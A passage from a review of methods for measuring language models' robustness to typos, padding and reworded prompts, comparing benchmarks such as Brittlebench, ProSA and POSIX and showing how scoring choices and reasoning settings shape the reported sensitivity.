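Earlier work on translation tested whether training on synthetic noise prepares a model for real errors. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, none of the models that Belinkov and Bisk trained only on synthetic noise did well on natural noise. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their synthetic noise directly covered neither kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports substantial gains on natural errors after adding deletions and insertions to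 the training noise. MulTypo includes both, but it has no rule for spelling a word as it sounds. It therefore models accidental typos better than mistakes by people who don't know the spelling.

### Attempts at a common protocol

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a model-centred evaluation that replaces the single attack with a fixed set of tests. The tests cover eight kinds of edit: typos, look-alike characters, phonetic spellings, synonyms, words that fit the context, changed word endings, changed syntax and irrelevant additions. They label each kind by whether ordinary users, attackers or both are likely to produce it. The tester applies each kind of edit at several strengths and records average and worst-case accuracy.

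The scores for different strengths then become one number. Let θ₁ be the score at the heaviest level of editing and θₙ the score at the lightest. Starting from V₁ = θ₁, the tester computes

Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

until all the levels are included. With β at 0.5, the lightest level has half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. The proposal favours light edits because they are more likely to leave the correct answer unchanged. In a check by human annotators, only 20% to 32% of the examples from three existing attacks were valid.

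For rule-based typos in SST-2, RoBERTa got every version right for 35.5% of the texts at the lightest level, 13.5% at the next, and close to zero at the heaviest. The final score was 21.4. The same results would give 30.6 with β at 0.2 and 9.6 with β at 0.8. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to put more weight on heavy edits, but in their formula a smaller β puts more weight on light edits.

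This protocol fixes the kinds of edit, their strength levels and the rule for combining scores. The levels aren't equivalent across kinds of edit, because a strength of 10% means something different for letters, words and syntax. Datasets also still differ in length and redundancy. Chen and colleagues tested the protocol only on RoBERTa and only on classification tasks (sentiment, news topics and hate speech), so it offers no way to compare a label with a translation.

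Metamorphic testing can cover more tasks because it needs no gold answers. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, including 32 for sentiment and 24 for translation. They ran about 560,000 tests with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using 36 of the relations on four tasks that did not include translation. LLMorph, the open-source tool that runs the tests, still covered only those 36 relations according to *LLMORPH* (2026).

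| Task | Average words per text | Tests in which the relation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 137 | 12% |
| Inference | 20 | 17% |
| Sentiment | 19 | 25% |
| Identifying relations between entities | 182 | 32% |

Models appear less robust on sentiment than on inference here, although a typo often leaves the opinion in a text unchanged. A likely reason is how the outputs were compared. An inference test failed if the model's output changed from one of three labels to another, while the sentiment outputs were numerical scores. Replacing "great" with "superb" might raise such a score without any mistake by the model. For question answering and relations between entities, a separate program judged whether two free-text answers were similar enough. The tasks were also tested with partly different sets of relations. Some sentiment tests required the score to become stronger, for example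 after an emphatic adverb was added.

Cho and colleagues inspected 967 of the reported failures by hand, and 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little, such as turning "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Errors in comparing outputs were concentrated in the two tasks with free-text answers, so false alarms don't affect all tasks equally. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong, so a model can have a low failure rate and still be consistently wrong.

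Other proposals standardise a smaller part of the process. Tran's service supplies the edits but runs no model and computes no score, so two studies that use it could apply the same typos and still report losses that aren't comparable. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's scores into a part due to rewording and a part due to differences between items. A shared score wouldn't necessarily give a stable ranking of edits either. Chan and colleagues conclude that the order of their edits, from most to least harmful, depends on the measure and is only partly the same across models.

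None of the studies above used the same damaged sentences for every task, which would allow a more direct comparison. A tester could put typos into one set of film-review sentences, then ask a model to identify each sentence's sentiment, compare the sentence with a clean paraphrase, and translate it into German. The text length and typos would then be the same for every task, so any remaining difference in scores would come from what each task requires and how the tester scores it.

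## How scoring and prompt wording affect measured robustness

Even if every task used the same damaged sentences, scores would still differ because they also depend on how the tester phrases the request, how a program reads the reply and which settings the model runs with.

A classifier trained on film reviews returns the same label each time it receives the same text. A general language model writes free text, so the tester has to extract a label from replies such as "Positive", "The reviewer liked it" or a long analysis. The model usually picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same review can get different labels on different runs. Many recent models also write hidden reasoning before they reply, and the tester can increase, reduce or turn off this reasoning.

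Changing the input can cause a scoring program to misread the reply. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 nano received legal questions with typos and instructions to reply with only the letter of the right option. It began several replies with "Likely a typo..." instead. A program that took the first letter of the reply would record "L" and mark the answer wrong, even if the model went on to name the right option.

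### Separating hard questions from fragile ones

For the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues took questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave them to eight models in clean form and with 15 kinds of edit. They record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then split the variance of these results in two:

total variance = variance between the items' average scores + average variance within an item

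The first term, the item part, is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second, the prompt part, is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers two items in four wordings each.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within the item |
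|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

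Prompt wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Because the brittleness score is the share of variance that comes from the edits, it can be high for a model that hardly ever fails. A model that gets 99 of 100 items right in every wording and the last one right in half of them would score 50%. A second model that gets 40 items always right, 40 always wrong and 20 right in half the wordings would score only 20%, even though it has 20 unstable items instead of one. Romanou and colleagues find a similar effect between benchmarks. More than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came from the edits, and they attribute this to many models having reached about the same level on it.

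Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so the prompt part also includes randomness in the model's answers. If the model had a 50% chance of getting item B right however it was worded, four runs would often produce two right answers and two wrong ones, and the brittleness score would again be two thirds. They therefore call the prompt part an upper bound on the effect of the edits. The prompt part also grows if the tester picks harsher edits, so scores can be compared only if they come from the same set of edits.

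### Losses by kind of edit

The edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits are typos, dropped function words, and extra, missing or misplaced spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes a persona or an emotional appeal. Rewording uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the question. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful edit in each group.

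| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

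Reporting the worst edit overstates the typical loss. Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and typos lowered it by 4.3, but the six word-level edits lowered it by only 3.2 on average. For GPT-5, the average was 5.5. The typos were also far denser than in ordinary writing, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one.

Some of the lost points may come from edits that left questions without a clear right answer, rather than from model failures. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level edits, and it found only five whose gold answer no longer held. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. Since GPT-5 accepted nearly every question, the experts probably rejected most of the other 6%. If so, such questions could account for a few points of the loss from these edits.

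GPT-5 had lower clean accuracy than Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, probably because GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves at its normal settings.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that includes cases where only two nearly equal models traded places. The rank correlation is more informative because it reflects how much the order changed. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, and between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with line breaks or quotation marks.

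Padding does surprising harm, given that it removes nothing from the question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks at each end of the question, and 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples. Guessing would score about 25%, and the scoring program accepts only an option letter inside a special answer tag, so many of the model's replies probably had no letter there. The main results don't count such replies.

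Scoring and set-up also affected the results of two other tests. On the programming problems in HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the damage into its code. For example, it kept a variable name that the edit had split into "numbe r", so the program wouldn't run. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on clean text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on clean versions of 100 problems from the same set. This 41-point gap must come mostly from the set-up, and it is larger than nearly all the losses that either study attributes to edits.

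### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates. A template is the wording around the question, such as "Choose the correct option", and the format of the options.

Two scoring methods were compared. The older one follows fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program looks up the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and takes the highest, without having the model write a reply. A model that would have written "The answer is B" may give "B" a low probability as the opening, and a new template can change that probability without changing the answer the model would have written. In the other method, a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the full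 reply and decides whether it matches the gold answer.

With the fixed rules, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 1.7 is probably meant.)

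Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the rules accept equal expressions that are written differently, and they do as well as the judge. Fixed rules are therefore a problem only when they miss correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation is still low at 0.50, so better scoring doesn't make every ranking stable.

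Hua and colleagues also had people mark 3,600 answers, 12 for each of 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. They take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, whether at least one answer was correct depended on the template. The models always output the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences. Averages stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out, as did the answer flips found with the perturber tool. Steady averages may be good enough for comparing models, but they don't help a user who asks one question in one wording.

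### How far the two studies conflict

The studies mostly change different things. Hua and colleagues vary the template but not the question, while the largest losses that Romanou and colleagues report for commercial models come from damage to the question. A typo can destroy a word needed to answer the question, and better scoring can't restore it. The results are roughly consistent where the studies make the most similar changes. Rewording lowered accuracy by no more than about a point for Claude Opus 4.5 and the open models, and every rewording raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 5.7 points.

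One weakness in this agreement is that language models wrote the new wordings in both studies. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such text may be easier for models because it is more standard than what people write.

The real conflict between the two studies is over padding and added context, which leave the question unchanged but sharply lower some open models' scores. Hua and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but neither study scored the same padded prompts both ways, which would show how much of the drop comes from unreadable replies.

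Other work supports the view that strong models are robust to new templates. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, one set out a method and the role of an expert, and one demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Steady averages can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out, but scores this high leave little room for them. Between GPT-5's best prompt, with 1.2% errors, and its worst, with 1.4%, at most 2.6% of the answers can have changed from right to wrong or back. The weaker models' averages were also steady, at 57% to 58% for one of them, but at that accuracy many more answers could have changed.

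*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found a similar result when testing how models choose whom to help first, rather than their accuracy. A language model reworded 285 questions, and 262 passed two independent judges. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices after the rewording. These results do not cover instructions found by searching for wording that causes failures, as in PromptRobust.

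### Indices of sensitivity to wording

Two indices from 2024 measure sensitivity differently from the brittleness score. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, take every pair of wordings of an item and average the difference in correctness:

sensitivity of an item = average of |Y(p) − Y(q)| over all pairs of wordings p and q

In the two-item example, item A scores 0. Item B scores two thirds because in four of its six pairs of wordings, only one of the two answers is right. The average is one third, which is half the brittleness score.

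With a fixed number of wordings, this index is a multiple of Brittlebench's prompt part. Unlike the brittleness score, it isn't divided by the total variance, so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The imaginary model with one unstable item in 100 scores 0.007 on the index and the one with 20 scores 0.13, but the first had the worse brittleness score. Zhuo and colleagues count a model as highly robust below 0.1. Their index better indicates how often a change of wording will matter to a user. The brittleness score is more useful for judging a benchmark, because it measures the share of the variation that comes from wording. Y can also be a quality score between 0 and 1, so the ProSA index could apply to translation.

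Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, ignore correctness and compare probabilities. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the wordings, yⱼ the reply to wording xⱼ, and Lⱼ the number of tokens in that reply. The index is the average, over all ordered pairs of different wordings, of

|log P(yⱼ given xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ given xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

Suppose a model answers "yes" to two wordings of a prompt, with a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. POSIX gives log(0.9 / 0.6), or 0.41, even though the answer is the same, so it can detect a drop in confidence before the answer changes. But a model that is wrong with the same confidence every time gets 0, the best possible score. The tester also needs token probabilities for replies the model didn't choose, which many commercial services don't provide.

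On multiple-choice questions, all eight open models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested were most sensitive to changes in the template. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, had a POSIX sensitivity score of 1.46 for new templates, 0.13 for paraphrases and 0.11 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight models. The template result fits Hua and colleagues' argument, because a new template can change the form of answer a model is likely to give, and POSIX counts that change as sensitivity.

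Both studies found that a single worked example in the prompt usually reduced sensitivity. They agree less about the effect of model size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but three Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. *LANTERN* also finds no clear link between size and robustness to typos. On one reasoning benchmark, Phi-4 had the largest loss, while some smaller models improved slightly.

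*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measures how consistently models answer reworded questions. Each question has three wordings, and the model answers each wording eight times with the options in different orders. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three wordings' accuracies, averages it over all questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so a higher score means more consistency. On general knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, which correspond to average standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.22.

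The comparison puts Llama 3.1 8B at a disadvantage, because Choi kept only questions that this model had answered inconsistently. It may also favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote one of the wordings. On mathematics, Mistral 7B scored higher for consistency than Llama 3.1 8B (2.73 against 1.92) but got fewer answers right (34% against 74%). Training Llama to check its answer against a paraphrase raised its consistency on mathematics to 2.32 but lowered its accuracy to 69%.

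### Where a longer text changes

When the output is a summary or a translation, a score for the whole text can hide one important change, such as a lost "not". In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the output into segments at its punctuation marks. They match the segments produced from clean text with those produced from perturbed text, and measure how far each one has drifted in meaning. If four segments stay the same and a fifth drifts by 0.5, the average drift is only 0.1. Their training method penalises both the average drift and, through a smoothed maximum, the drift of the worst segment.

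However, their evaluation uses scores for whole summaries, and these scores can contradict each other. A T5 model trained with either the new method or an older one called SMART summarised medical articles that contained typos.

| Measure of change under typos (lower is better) | SMART | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in word overlap with the reference | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Drift in meaning from the clean summary | 0.64 | 0.13 |
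| Share of words edited | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The new method is six times worse by the first measure and far better by the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the overlap fell partly because the summaries used valid paraphrases. The last row makes this explanation doubtful, since a summary in which 8% of the words changed can't contain much paraphrasing. The results are too inconsistent to show clearly which model is more robust.

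### Repeated runs

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by running each wording several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four related versions, and each model answered every version six times.

The main measure is the probability that four runs of each version, 16 in all, are correct. For one version with c right answers out of six, the probability that four randomly chosen runs are all right is

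C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. A model that is right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% but a probability of only 5/15, or one third.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they answered between 80.5% and 92.4% of questions correctly in all 16 runs. If errors were independent across runs, that share would be between 52% and 72%. The models' mistakes were therefore concentrated on certain questions, as they were in the film reviews that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used.

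These figures don't isolate the effect of rewording, because the four versions can have different correct answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only versions that at least one model had failed during development, and more than half of the questions include an image. But applying the same design to edits that preserve meaning would fix the main weakness of Brittlebench. Running each wording several times separates the variance due to the item, the wording and chance.

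### More reasoning, more or less robustness

Reasoning usually raises accuracy on clean text. Ku found that turning it off lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 points. It is less clear whether reasoning also makes models more robust to damaged text. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

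Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-5.4, released in 2026. They damaged 10% of the words in four sets of 100 questions and ran the model with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Task | Wrong keys, off | Wrong keys, high | Swapped letters, off | Swapped letters, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
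| PIQA (everyday physics) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps because an early misreading carries through more steps. But on PIQA, reasoning helped against both kinds of typo. Each task had 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points, and in one case accuracy rose by three points.

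The edits could also change numbers. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem's answer, but a model that solves the altered problem correctly is still marked wrong. In the open models that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested on GSM8K, character swaps turned 77% of correct answers into wrong ones when they changed a number and 33% when they didn't. The GSM8K losses therefore overstate GPT-5.4's sensitivity to typos. Changed numbers can't explain the gap on HellaSwag, which depends much less on numbers.

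A larger loss in accuracy may also just reflect higher accuracy on the clean inputs. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 42% of the clean mathematical problems and 40% of those with swapped letters. With it, GPT-4o solved 90% and 70%. The loss grew from 2 points to 20, but GPT-4o still solved more of the problems with swapped letters when it used reasoning.

A prompt that warned Llama 3.1 8B about typos lowered its accuracy on damaged text in all four combinations of task and typo. Asking the same model to repair the text before answering cut its score on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to rewritten passages, but BoolQ has yes-or-no answers and guessing would score about 50%, so most of the replies probably contained neither answer.

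The effect of reasoning also differs between models. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) inserted false medical claims into questions, which changes the input much more than a meaning-preserving edit does. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate for one kind of false claim from 39.6% to 36.1% in GPT-5.4, but raised it from 61.7% to 65.0% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

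Small effects of this kind need replication, because a fault in the testing software can produce them. Earlier versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 problems about rules with exceptions when its reasoning was set to low. The model solved all 11 when the test was repeated with every call recorded, and the paper withdrew the finding as a probable software error.
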